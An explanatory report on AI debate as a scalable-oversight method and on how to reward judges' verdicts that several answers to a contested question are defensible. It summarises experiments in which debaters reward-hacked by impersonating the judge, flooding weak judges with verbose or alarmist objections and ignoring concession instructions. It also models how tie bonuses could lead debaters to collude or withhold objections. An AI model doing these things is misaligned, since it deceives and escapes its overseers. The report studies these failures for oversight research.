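# Rewarding pluralistic verdicts in AI debate on contested questions

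## How AI debate rewards its debaters, and why contested questions are a problem

In AI debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or another AI system. The judge's decision can serve as the debaters' training reward. Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor could not check alone. The judge normally gives a single verdict, which names one answer as the winner.

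Single verdicts suit questions with one right answer better than contested questions, where informed people still disagree after hearing the main arguments. The best-supported conclusion on a contested question may be that several answers are defensible, meaning that a person can maintain each of them against the known objections, even if it is not the best one. A judge who reaches this conclusion gives a pluralistic verdict. Debate training has no standard reward for that verdict, and it is not obvious what the reward should be, since the ordinary scheme works by making one debater lose.

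### The procedure and its reward

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the procedure for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Its simplest version runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
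5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

Reinforcement learning uses this reward to train the debaters. Over many debates, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make statements that earned a high reward more likely. Usually one model plays both debaters (self-play), so each debater faces an opponent of about its own strength.

Suppose the judge picks the first debater with probability p. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, the first debater expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the second expects 1 − 2p. Some versions use the judge's probability directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets the first debater's expected payoff at p and the second's at 1 − p. These payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, but this changes only the scale, so the best strategies stay the same.

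Designs also differ in who picks the answers. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose, so that no debater has to defend an answer it considers false. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, assigned each debater one of two candidate answers to a reading-comprehension question, and half the time a debater had to argue for the wrong one.

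Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can stop as soon as it has stated its answer, so users need not see a debate. The lasting product of debate training is therefore a model that tends to give some answers and not others, so it matters a great deal what the judge rewarded.

### Why one debater has to lose

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because an equally strong opponent will expose a lie.

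Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument rather than a full list of considerations for each destination. The hope is that two strong debaters will find the line that decides the question.

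A result from complexity theory supports the hope in an idealised case. A judge that can only run computations whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if two perfect players debate before it. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. The 2018 experiment was much more modest. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit for 59.4% of images. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won on 88.9%.

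Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so two debaters who share a reward could agree on statements that sound consistent but are false. They preferred to have the debaters compete strictly, so that each gains from the other's errors.

The 2018 proposal has no verdict for a question with several good answers. The closest it comes is letting a debater admit ignorance. A debater could argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and the opponent could reply by showing an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward the admission only if the debater argues for it successfully, since otherwise professing ignorance would win every debate. One side still wins and the other loses. They also see that the balance is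 hard to monitor. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice if a debater claimed to know the answer when it should have admitted ignorance and its opponent could not win by pointing that out.

Irving and colleagues are openly doubtful about debate on value questions. They write that a reader could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but remain sceptical that it works for complex moral questions, where a judge may hold on to a mistaken first sentiment. People show belief bias, which means they rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote of several judges or learning which questions people judge badly. They leave experiments on moral questions with biased judges to future work.

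### Debate training in 2026

Until 2026, researchers mostly tested debate without training models to debate. The clearest result from training them comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its work gets worse.

The experimenters trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. In the debate version, a solver wrote a solution, a critic argued against it, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge was not trained. The experimenters sampled its decision eight times per debate and used the average as the reward, so a solver with six of the eight votes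 received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, they trained a baseline model on the judge's assessment of solutions alone, with no critic, and a third model on the known correct answers as an approximate ceiling.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the ceiling run, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of cases, and accuracy fell, whereas accuracy held in training with a critic.

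When the experimenters set no length limit on the critic's responses, it learned to win almost every debate with long-winded objections, because the judge favoured verbosity. Limits of up to 150 words controlled this. Some critics were told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward for defeating the solver overrode the instruction, and by late training they rarely conceded. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes critics that wrote in capitals and announced catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The experimenters can tolerate much of such behaviour because they keep only the solver's first response after training.

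Kenton and colleagues also ran preliminary debates that permitted draws, and these did no better than the baseline, or did worse. This is weak evidence against rewarding pluralistic verdicts, because the solver's final answer in their game is either right or wrong. Exactly one side deserves to win, so a draw can only mean that the judge is uncertain, not that both sides have a defensible answer.

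Concurrent work, published on the forum LessWrong, had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, that experiment also used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, but with the open model Qwen3-30B and easier problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judging got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, because the model could solve most of them before training began, so the experimenters handicapped it by limiting the length of its reasoning. The two experiments differ on how badly judges fare, but both found critics that benefited from bad arguments.

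Without training any models, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests the narrower question of whether a critic helps a weak judge to label answers correctly. It compares debate with consultancy, in which the solver argues for its own answer and nobody replies, on 976 programming problems and the 120 abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. It scores judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The final column of the table shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

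| Task | Debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked the answer: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
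| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no difference in two. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two failed pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges tended to summarise what it had told them. They acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample.

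All of these experiments deliberately used questions with known right answers, because otherwise no one could tell whether a judge had made a mistake. Kenton and colleagues list value judgments among the tasks where oversight matters most, and warn that without an objective truth, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that only sound plausible. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* opens with a similar worry that, on questions that are hard to verify, models may become compelling faster than they become accurate. A later section covers the few studies of debate on subjective questions.

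### Newcomb's problem and the cause of global warming

Newcomb's problem, the first of two examples used throughout this report, is a puzzle about rational choice that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. The argument for taking one box is that, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who do so get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. The argument for taking both is that your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and whatever it holds, you get $1,000 more by taking both. Decision theorists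 have argued over this for half a century, and serious people hold each view while knowing the objections to it.

The other example is whether humans caused most of the recent warming of the climate. The public is split on this too, especially in the United States, but the evidence consistently supports a human cause. Greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, and measurements show both. A brighter sun should have warmed both layers. Climate scientists have examined the rival explanations and found that they cannot account for the trend. The question is not contested in the sense defined above, because the disagreement does not persist among people who study it and know the main arguments.

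A good reward scheme should allow a pluralistic verdict on Newcomb's problem but not reward one on the cause of warming. Counting how many people hold each view will not distinguish the two questions.

### What a forced winner teaches

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the two answers to Newcomb's problem are equally well supported. A judge who must name a winner will name one anyway. A simple model shows where the reward then comes from. Let the probability that the judge picks the debater who argues for one box be

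p = σ(g + b + s).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. The strength gap, g, is the real difference in how well the two answers are supported. The judge's prior lean towards one box is b, and s is that debater's advantage in persuasive skill. The model isn't based on data, but it illustrates the problem. When g = 0, the reward depends entirely on the judge's lean and the debaters' skill.

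In self-play one model argues both sides, so s should average out to roughly zero, leaving b. Suppose b gives "one box" 60% of the verdicts. A debater who answers "one box" against an opponent who answers "two" then expects 2 × 0.6 − 1 = +0.2, and the opponent expects −0.2. If both give the same answer, each expects 0. If the opponent answers "one box" with probability x, answering "one box" earns 0.2(1 − x) on average and answering "two" earns −0.2x. "One box" therefore earns 0.2 more for every value of x. Unless something else in the training prevents it, the model will learn to answer "one box" nearly every time, even though the judge leans only 60 to 40 and the arguments favour neither side.

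Assigning each debater an answer would stop this drift, because debaters could no longer move to the favoured side. Training could then improve only their persuasive skill. Some of that skill is useful, such as finding the best objection, but it also includes writing in capitals and alleging catastrophic flaws.

No published result tests this prediction on a contested question, but a side experiment in mathematics is consistent with it. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem, without a debate, and asked it to pick the better one. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser 0. They expected the comparison to make the judge harder to fool, but reward hacking set in faster than when the judge graded single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. When both solutions are correct, the judge can only choose between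 them on those other grounds. The experiment was preliminary, and such a failure is easier to detect in mathematics than on a contested question.

It is harder to check whether debate works on contested questions. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that evaluators could use a more powerful AI judge's verdict in place of the true answer. That is reasonable where a stronger judge makes fewer errors. On Newcomb's problem, however, a stronger judge may only lean a different way, and we would learn only which side it favours. The condition that Elasky and colleagues propose has the same problem, because measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge requires knowing which answers are right.

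A deeper problem is that more debating may not lead to a fact that settles the question. In the vacation example, the argument narrows until it reaches something the judge can check, such as how long a passport takes. The two sides of Newcomb's problem already agree on every fact about the boxes. They disagree on a principle, namely whether a rational person should count what a choice indicates about the world or only what it causes. Narrowing the debate to that principle shows the judge why the two sides disagree, but leaves no fact to decide between them. Irving and colleagues write that debate is not working if each new statement swings the judge to the other side, even at the end. On a contested question, that swinging might be an accurate response to the arguments.

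For the cause of warming, however, g is large, and with a competent judge it should outweigh a modest lean or a gifted advocate. Naming one winner is then right, and the reward trains the AI to give a true answer. Any alternative to the single verdict must also reward the true answer in such cases.

Research on pluralistic alignment, the study of how AI systems can serve people with different values and views, suggests three candidate forms of verdict. Under Overton pluralism, a system presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A judge could do the same with a set verdict, which lists the defensible answers. Under steerable pluralism, a system answers from a perspective the user specifies. The corresponding conditional verdict gives the winning answer for a stated value, theory or perspective. Under distributional pluralism, a system gives each answer as often as a given population does.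 The corresponding distribution verdict assigns each answer a share or probability.

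## What it means to say that several answers are defensible

A judge could call more than one answer defensible on at least six grounds: the evidence is too thin to decide, the question has several readings, the answer depends on values, the same evidence permits different rational conclusions, the options are on a par or impossible to compare, or there is no fact of the matter. This list draws on epistemology and the philosophy of value and is not a tested design for AI judges.

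### Thin evidence

Sometimes everything known so far fits several answers, although further evidence could decide between them. Jackson and LaFore give an example from palaeontology in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*. *Stegosaurus* had plates and spikes along its spine. Given the same evidence, some researchers think these regulated the animal's temperature, some think they were for defence, and others think they helped the animals recognise one another.

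When several answers are defensible because the evidence available now does not determine which theory to believe, philosophers of science call this transient underdetermination. It is much less controversial than global underdetermination, the thesis that even all possible evidence would leave every theory undecided.

Here "defensible" need only mean that nobody has ruled the answer out. To call several answers defensible, a judge would have to find that the known observations fit each about equally well. It would help if the debaters could describe an observation that would distinguish the answers, even though neither can supply it. The verdict is provisional, since new evidence, such as a new fossil, could overturn it.

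### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question has several readings, and each may have its own answer. If two debaters argue over whether law is a better career than music, one may be thinking of financial stability and the other of a sense of purpose. Philosophers call the respect in which someone compares two things the covering consideration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers hold that a comparison makes no sense without one.

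A judge can attribute a disagreement to ambiguity only if it disappears once the debaters agree on a reading. Newcomb's problem can be read as asking which choice the richer people made (one box) or which choice yields more money given what the boxes already hold (two boxes). Both sides can accept both answers and still disagree about what a rational person should do.

### Answers that depend on values

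Sometimes everyone understands a question the same way, but the answer depends on a value as well as the facts, and people can hold different values without making a mistake. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* gives the example of two people at a diner that serves only French fries and ice cream. One prefers salty snacks and the other sweet. Each should order what she likes, and each can see that the other is ordering correctly.

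In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith discusses the harder case of whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different value systems can reach different answers. Carlsmith adds that two people who start from the same value system may also disagree, because they extend its concepts to the new case in different ways. Naming a value may therefore not be enough to determine the answer.

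Several answers are defensible only if different values lead to different answers and the arguments give no good reason to reject any of those values. The second condition matters because almost any answer about what to do follows from some value. The values also have to be relevant to the question. People who care about cheap petrol and people who care about coral reefs may favour different climate policies, but their values make no difference to what caused the warming.

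### Whether the same evidence can permit different conclusions

Jurors who have heard the same testimony sometimes disagree about who committed the crime, though none of them seems unreasonable. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) uses such cases to argue for permissivism, the view that a body of evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude toward any given claim. That attitude might be belief, disbelief, suspended judgment or a particular degree of confidence (a credence).

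The *Stegosaurus* dispute shows how several answers being defensible differs from the evidence merely being thin. A defender of uniqueness can say that the evidence leaves all three theories open, so every researcher should suspend judgment. A permissivist can say that each researcher may go on believing a different theory, which is how Jackson and LaFore treat the case. A judge who lists all three theories as defensible could mean either.

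The philosopher Roger White attacked permissivism in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). He imagines two pills, one that makes you believe a claim and one that makes you believe its denial. You can examine the evidence or take a pill at random. Examining the evidence seems a better way to reach the truth. But if the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, then either pill gives you a belief as rational as any you could form by examining the evidence. A permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer the evidence to a pill, and whichever belief she forms looks arbitrary.

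Schoenfield replies that people form beliefs from evidence using their own epistemic standards, which they expect to lead them to the truth. If a pill changed a person's belief but not her standards, she might end up with a belief that her standards reject. A pill that changed both would look no better to her beforehand, because she trusts her present standards more than the ones she would acquire. She therefore has a reason to examine the evidence rather than take either pill.

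The same idea answers the simpler objection that evidence cannot support both a claim and its denial. According to Schoenfield, no single set of standards supports both. On some questions, though, different reasonable ways of weighing the evidence support different answers.

White's side can ask why a person should trust her own standards if others are equally rational. Schoenfield concedes that the person has no independent reason to, but argues that defenders of uniqueness cannot independently justify their standards either. That answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it does not show that more than one set of standards is rational. Schoenfield's argument for that relies partly on how precise rational standards would have to be if uniqueness were true. There would be some exact number of black ravens, say 28, that a person must see before she can rationally believe that all ravens are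 black, and it is hard to see how anyone could work out that number just by being rational.

The examples of reasonable disagreement are also open to dispute. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors at the same trial, for example, bring different lifetimes of experience to it. Schoenfield accepts that this explains some disagreements but doubts that it explains those among palaeontologists, whose relevant evidence is mostly in books and papers they can all read. Goldman's point also applies to AI judges. Two models that read the same debate may have learned different things in training, so different verdicts do not show that both are defensible given the arguments.

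The philosopher Thomas Kelly suggests another argument for permissivism, based on William James's remark that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. In Horowitz's paraphrase, two people agree that the evidence favours the Democrat in an election. The one who cares more about believing truths has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the one who cares more about avoiding error has a credence of 0.6. Kelly finds it plausible that both are reasonable, though he does not fully endorse the argument.

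Horowitz objects that, on a popular theory of rational credence, this difference in goals makes no difference to what anyone should believe. The theory scores credences for accuracy and tells people to hold the credence they expect to score best. It accepts only strictly proper scoring rules, under which a person with coherent credences always expects her present credence to do better than any other. Take the person at 0.6, who is considering some other credence c. Under a quadratic rule her expected penalty is

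0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c²,

which is lowest when c = 0.6. Under a logarithmic rule it is

−0.6 ln c − 0.4 ln(1 − c),

which is also lowest when c = 0.6, although this rule punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. Changing how much she dislikes error therefore gives her no reason to change her credence. Horowitz considers revising the theory to make room for Kelly's suggestion, but thinks the costs are significant.

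The objection applies only to credences. It leaves open whether two people with the same credence could rationally differ about accepting a claim outright. It also does not affect Schoenfield's argument, which does not depend on James's two goals.

Uniqueness is a claim about every body of evidence, so permissivists need only one counterexample to refute it, as Forrester's *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* acknowledges. This doesn't help a judge much, since the judge needs to know whether the question at hand is such a case. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* argues that in many philosophical disagreements, permissivism fails to show that both sides are rational. Even a convinced permissivist would therefore need a further argument that more than one answer to Newcomb's problem is defensible.

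Anyone arguing that several answers are defensible would have to identify two sets of standards, show that each leads from the same evidence to a different answer, and show that neither debater can find fault with the other's standards. Informed people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for half a century, which is some evidence that more than one answer to it is defensible, but the disagreement would also exist if one side were making a mistake that is very hard to notice.

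Permissivism of this kind does not imply a tie. Jackson and LaFore distinguish the claim that the evidence alone fails to determine a rational attitude from the much stronger claim that nothing else about the person's situation determines it either. Schoenfield needs only the weaker claim. On that view, a judge also has standards, which may favour one answer. The judge could then say that its own standards favour "one box" but that "two boxes" is also a rational conclusion. A verdict of "tie" would omit which answer the judge's standards favour.

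### Parity and the small-improvement argument

Some contested questions are about which of two options is better. The usual answers are that the first is better, that it is worse, or that the two are equally good. In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues for a fourth, that the two are on a par. This means they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

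The main support for this is the small-improvement argument, which Chang's *Hard Choices* illustrates with a choice of dessert. Let A be a slice of apple pie, A+ the same slice with whipped cream, and B a lemon sorbet. All that matters is how good each tastes to you now.

1. You taste A and B, and judge that neither is better.
2. A+ tastes better than A.
3. You taste A+ and B, and judge that A+ is still not better than B.
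4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3.
5. A is therefore not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

Chang chose the dessert example to answer the objection that you don't know which is better. You have tasted both, and you are the authority on what tastes good to you. For choices where nobody has that authority, she argues that people can still be confident enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and that the two are not equal.

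The reply works only if the person has judged that neither option is better. Someone who can't decide whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem would probably still be undecided if the transparent box held $1,100 instead of $1,000. She thinks one choice may well be right but doesn't know which, so her indecision doesn't show that the two are on a par. Insensitivity to a small improvement could therefore reflect either parity or uncertainty, which matters when it is used to test AI judges.

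Another objection appeals to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that one of the three ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which. The philosopher John Broome defends such a view using a principle about comparisons that has attracted many counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says these weaken his argument but notes a simpler reason to favour vagueness. Everyone already accepts that some words are vague, so this explanation doesn't require a new relation. Chang replies that if it were indeterminate which option is better, you could rationally settle the matter however you liked, and that this misses what makes such choices hard.

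Even if the small-improvement argument succeeds, the options might be incomparable, with no positive relation between them. To rule this out, Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so we can work back up the series and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

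Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning produces the old paradox in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, describes the case for parity as an argument by elimination. Such an argument is only as strong as its case against each rival explanation, and vagueness seems the hardest rival to rule out.

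A judge can find that neither option is better and that they are not exactly equal without settling this dispute. It would have to state the respect in which it is comparing them, consider each option's advantages in that respect, and check that a modest improvement to either one would not change the judgment. To call the options on a par, it would also need a reason to think they are comparable.

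A debater cannot establish that several answers are defensible just by showing that two values have no common unit of measurement. Chang points out that no unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, but the achievement obviously contributes more.

### No fact of the matter

There is no fact of the matter when a question has no correct answer, so even knowing everything relevant would not settle it. If someone is borderline bald, counting their hairs will not show whether they are bald, because the meaning of "bald" does not settle it. Carlsmith gives the example of a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that copies itself by following simple rules. Someone might understand exactly how it works and still find no answer to whether it is alive.

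Indeterminacy differs from parity. If it is indeterminate which of two careers is better, "law is better" is neither true nor false. If the two careers are on a par, that is the true answer, and "law is better" is false.

To conclude that several answers are defensible, a judge would have to find that the debaters agree on the underlying facts, that they disagree only about how to apply a concept, and that nothing in the concept or its purpose favours one application. The last condition is hard to meet because people often begin with a vague concept and later find good reasons to draw the line in one place. Carlsmith says only that there may be no answer about the automaton, and that it is unclear whether there is a single correct way to extend our moral practices to pigs.

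### Truths that are expensive to find

In a debate, a question with no true answer can look the same as one whose answer is very hard to find, because in both cases the debaters run out of arguments before either side wins. But the judge should treat the two cases differently. If there is a true answer, more evidence, more computation or a better critic might reveal it, and a pluralistic verdict reflects only how far the debate got. If there isn't one, longer debates can still help people decide what they want or which principles they endorse.

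The complexity result behind debate concerns questions that have a definite answer even when the judge could never compute it alone, such as the value of a Go position. This difficulty is common in technical subjects and is not special to philosophy. If every contested question were like this, the aim would be to improve the debate until it reached the answer, and pluralistic verdicts would be a stopgap.

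Newcomb's problem is harder to classify. On one view, decision theory and ethics have no truths to discover, and people instead test their intuitions against one another and eventually choose which principles to live by. If so, training debaters to find the correct answer is a mistake, because there isn't one.

The opposing worry is that philosophers can be wrong for a long time and hard to persuade otherwise. Their beliefs may depend on which arguments they happened to encounter first. If so, we should expect persistent disagreement whether or not there is a truth, and a judge would be wrong to infer from the disagreement that there is no truth.

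A debater could make a more modest claim, that a question lies outside the range where a theory has proved reliable. Long before relativity or quantum theory, for example, a physicist could have said that nobody had tested Newton's laws at very high speeds or very small scales. A judge might be able to assess such a claim without knowing which theory is right or whether a complete theory exists.

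For Newcomb's problem, the judge could conclude that the familiar decision theories agree on ordinary choices but conflict when a predictor has already acted on a prediction of the choice, and that nobody has shown which theory to trust in such cases. This conclusion is weaker than saying there is no fact of the matter, and easier to support. It still depends on knowing roughly where each theory is reliable, and philosophers have much less evidence about that than physicists have for their theories. Philosophers know of particular cases where a decision theory seems to go wrong, but they cannot precisely describe the range of cases where it is right.

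### Naming the claim

A judge that calls several answers defensible should say which of the six claims it is making, because an opponent would have to refute each one differently.

| The judge's claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The evidence is too thin | Existing evidence already favours one answer |
| The question is ambiguous | The debaters still disagree after agreeing on a reading |
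| The answer depends on values | The same answer follows from all the values at issue, or the only value that changes it is indefensible |
| The evidence permits several conclusions | Only one answer follows from standards that a rational person could hold |
| The options are on a par or incomparable | One option is better in the stated respect, or the two are exactly equal |
| There is no fact of the matter | Some fact, or something in the concept itself, settles the question |

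A judge can make more than one of these claims about the same question, but it needs support for each. Evidence against one may not count against another. A new fossil could refute the claim that the evidence about *Stegosaurus* is too thin, but it would have no bearing on whether a cellular automaton is alive.

The question of what caused global warming shows why it is not enough to call several answers "defensible". A debater who wants a pluralistic verdict could say that serious people disagree and that certainty is impossible. If the debater has to say why several answers are defensible, the opponent can attack that specific reason. The cooling of the stratosphere counts against the claim that the evidence is too thin. Asking about "most of the recent warming" removes the obvious ambiguity, and values are irrelevant to what caused it. To argue that the evidence permits both conclusions,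 the debater would have to describe reasonable standards on which the stratospheric measurements don't matter, and then defend those standards.

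## Who gets the reward when the judge names no single winner

If a judge finds both answers to Newcomb's problem defensible, neither debater has won or lost, so the usual rewards of +1 for winning and −1 for losing do not apply. The developers could give both debaters zero reward or give both a bonus. They could also have one debater argue that several answers are defensible and the other argue against that claim, so that one of them still wins.

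Nobody has published a training run that compares these payoffs on contested questions. The nearest experiment is Kenton and colleagues' preliminary one with draws, which used mathematics problems with one right answer. Predictions about debaters' behavior therefore rest on arithmetic. The stronger debater here is the one more likely to convince this judge, whether because its answer is better supported or because the judge already leans that way. Let p be the probability that this debater would win if the judge had to pick a winner. Its expected payoff from a forced pick is then 2p − 1.

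### Paying both debaters nothing

If both debaters get 0 for a tie, ties lower the stronger debater's expected reward and raise the weaker one's. When the judge must pick a winner and p = 0.8, the stronger debater's expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and its opponent's is −0.6. A certain tie would make both 0. If the judge declares a tie with probability t and otherwise picks as before, the stronger debater's expected reward is (1 − t)(2p − 1), which is +0.45 when p is 0.8 and t is 0.25.

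Training would therefore teach a debater to argue for a tie when it is losing and against one when it is winning. Much of this is useful, because the payoffs still add up to zero. The debaters can't both gain by going easy on each other, and the stronger one has a reason to bring up every real difference between the answers. Suppose a debater who denies that humans caused global warming has a 5% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is −0.9, so it will argue that the question is still open. Its opponent would lose 0.9 if that argument succeeded, so the opponent has a strong reason to bring up evidence such as the cooling of the stratosphere.

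The scheme works less well when a tie is the right verdict. Evenly matched debaters expect a reward of 0 whether or not the judge declares a tie, so neither gains by explaining why both answers are defensible. If the arguments on Newcomb's problem are balanced but the judge picks "one box" 60% of the time, the debater for two boxes will argue for a tie to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. The debater for one box will oppose it just as hard. The judge learns little from seeing a debater argue for a tie, because the debater who is losing on global warming does the same.

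Ties also only slow the drift towards the judge's favourite answer. If the judge ties a fraction t of debates, that 60% lean gives "one box" an advantage of 0.2(1 − t) instead of 0.2, which is 0.02 when nine debates in ten are tied. Training still favours "one box", so a long enough run could produce the same model as training without ties.

The stronger debater's reward depends heavily on how often the judge declares a tie. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 13,952 comparisons between arguments, in which people declared ties 14% to 18% of the time, depending on whether they were comparing logic, rhetoric or dialectic. Mistral-7B, a small language model, declared ties in up to 92% of cases when the experimenters asked it to reason step by step, while larger models did so less often. The stronger debater's +0.6 falls to +0.51 if the judge declares ties 15%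 of the time, and to less than +0.05 at a tie rate of 92%, where the reward barely distinguishes good arguments from bad ones.

Punishing both debaters for an inconclusive debate can discourage good objections, even if developers do it to make the debaters try harder to settle the question. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, and an evenly matched debater notices a real flaw in its opponent's case that is hard to explain. If it raises the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused and declares a tie. Otherwise its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%. If a tie scores 0, raising the flaw changes the debater's expected score by 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.09. If a tie scores −1, the change is 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so the debater does better by not mentioning the flaw.

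### Paying both debaters a bonus

Suppose a tie pays both debaters +0.5, perhaps because the developers want to reward a balanced discussion. The stronger debater prefers a tie whenever its expected reward from a contest, 2p − 1, is less than 0.5, that is, when p is below 0.75. At p = 0.7, it expects +0.4 from a contest and +0.5 from a tie, while its opponent expects −0.4 from a contest and +0.5 from a tie. Both debaters then prefer a tie, so neither has a reason to contest the other's case.

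For any bonus r, both sides prefer a tie when the stronger side's chance of winning is below (1 + r)/2.

| Each debater's payoff for a tie | Both prefer a tie when the stronger side's chance is below |
|---|---|
| +0.1 | 55% |
| +0.5 | 75% |
| +0.8 | 90% |

Even a small bonus can encourage ties on questions that have a well-supported answer, not only on close ones, because p measures the chance of convincing a particular judge. After a full debate on whether humans are causing global warming, a weak judge might pick the correct side only 70% of the time. With a bonus of 0.5, both debaters would then prefer a tie.

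Training would reinforce whatever produces the tie, such as leaving out objections, granting doubtful points and describing the disagreement as deep. The judge might then reach its verdict quite honestly, because the debaters never showed it the strength gap. (A judge who earns partial credit for a pluralistic verdict would have a reason of its own to accept one.)

When the stronger debater's chance of winning is above 75%, it still does better by fighting in any single debate. Over many debates, however, the same model argues the stronger side about as often as the weaker one, so it averages 0 if it always fights and +0.5 if it always ties. Debaters that could remember earlier debates might therefore accept ties when stronger in return for ties when weaker, even at p = 0.8. Irving and colleagues point out that memory of earlier debates does not change the best strategy when the payoffs add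 up to zero, because a debater loses nothing by treating each debate separately. With the bonus for ties, the payoffs no longer add up to zero, so that argument no longer applies. It is unclear whether ordinary reinforcement learning would discover such an arrangement, but below 75% the debaters don't need one, because even the stronger debater does better by tying in a single debate.

This is the same problem that led Irving and colleagues to reject a shared reward for honesty. It arises when a tie gives the debaters a higher total payoff than a win for either one. Half a point each for a draw is harmless in a game that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, as in chess, because every result pays a total of 1. The incentives are then the same as in the ±1 game in which a tie pays nothing.

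### Treating pluralism as a claim that can lose

Irving and colleagues already require a debater who claims not to know the answer to win the argument for that claim, and one of their examples shows how a debate could test it. The debaters are asked who wins a long game with perfect play, but the debate allows only 100 moves. One debater claims that this is too few to settle the question. The two then play the game, with the claimant trying to last beyond 100 moves and the opponent trying to win within them. If the opponent succeeds, the claim fails.

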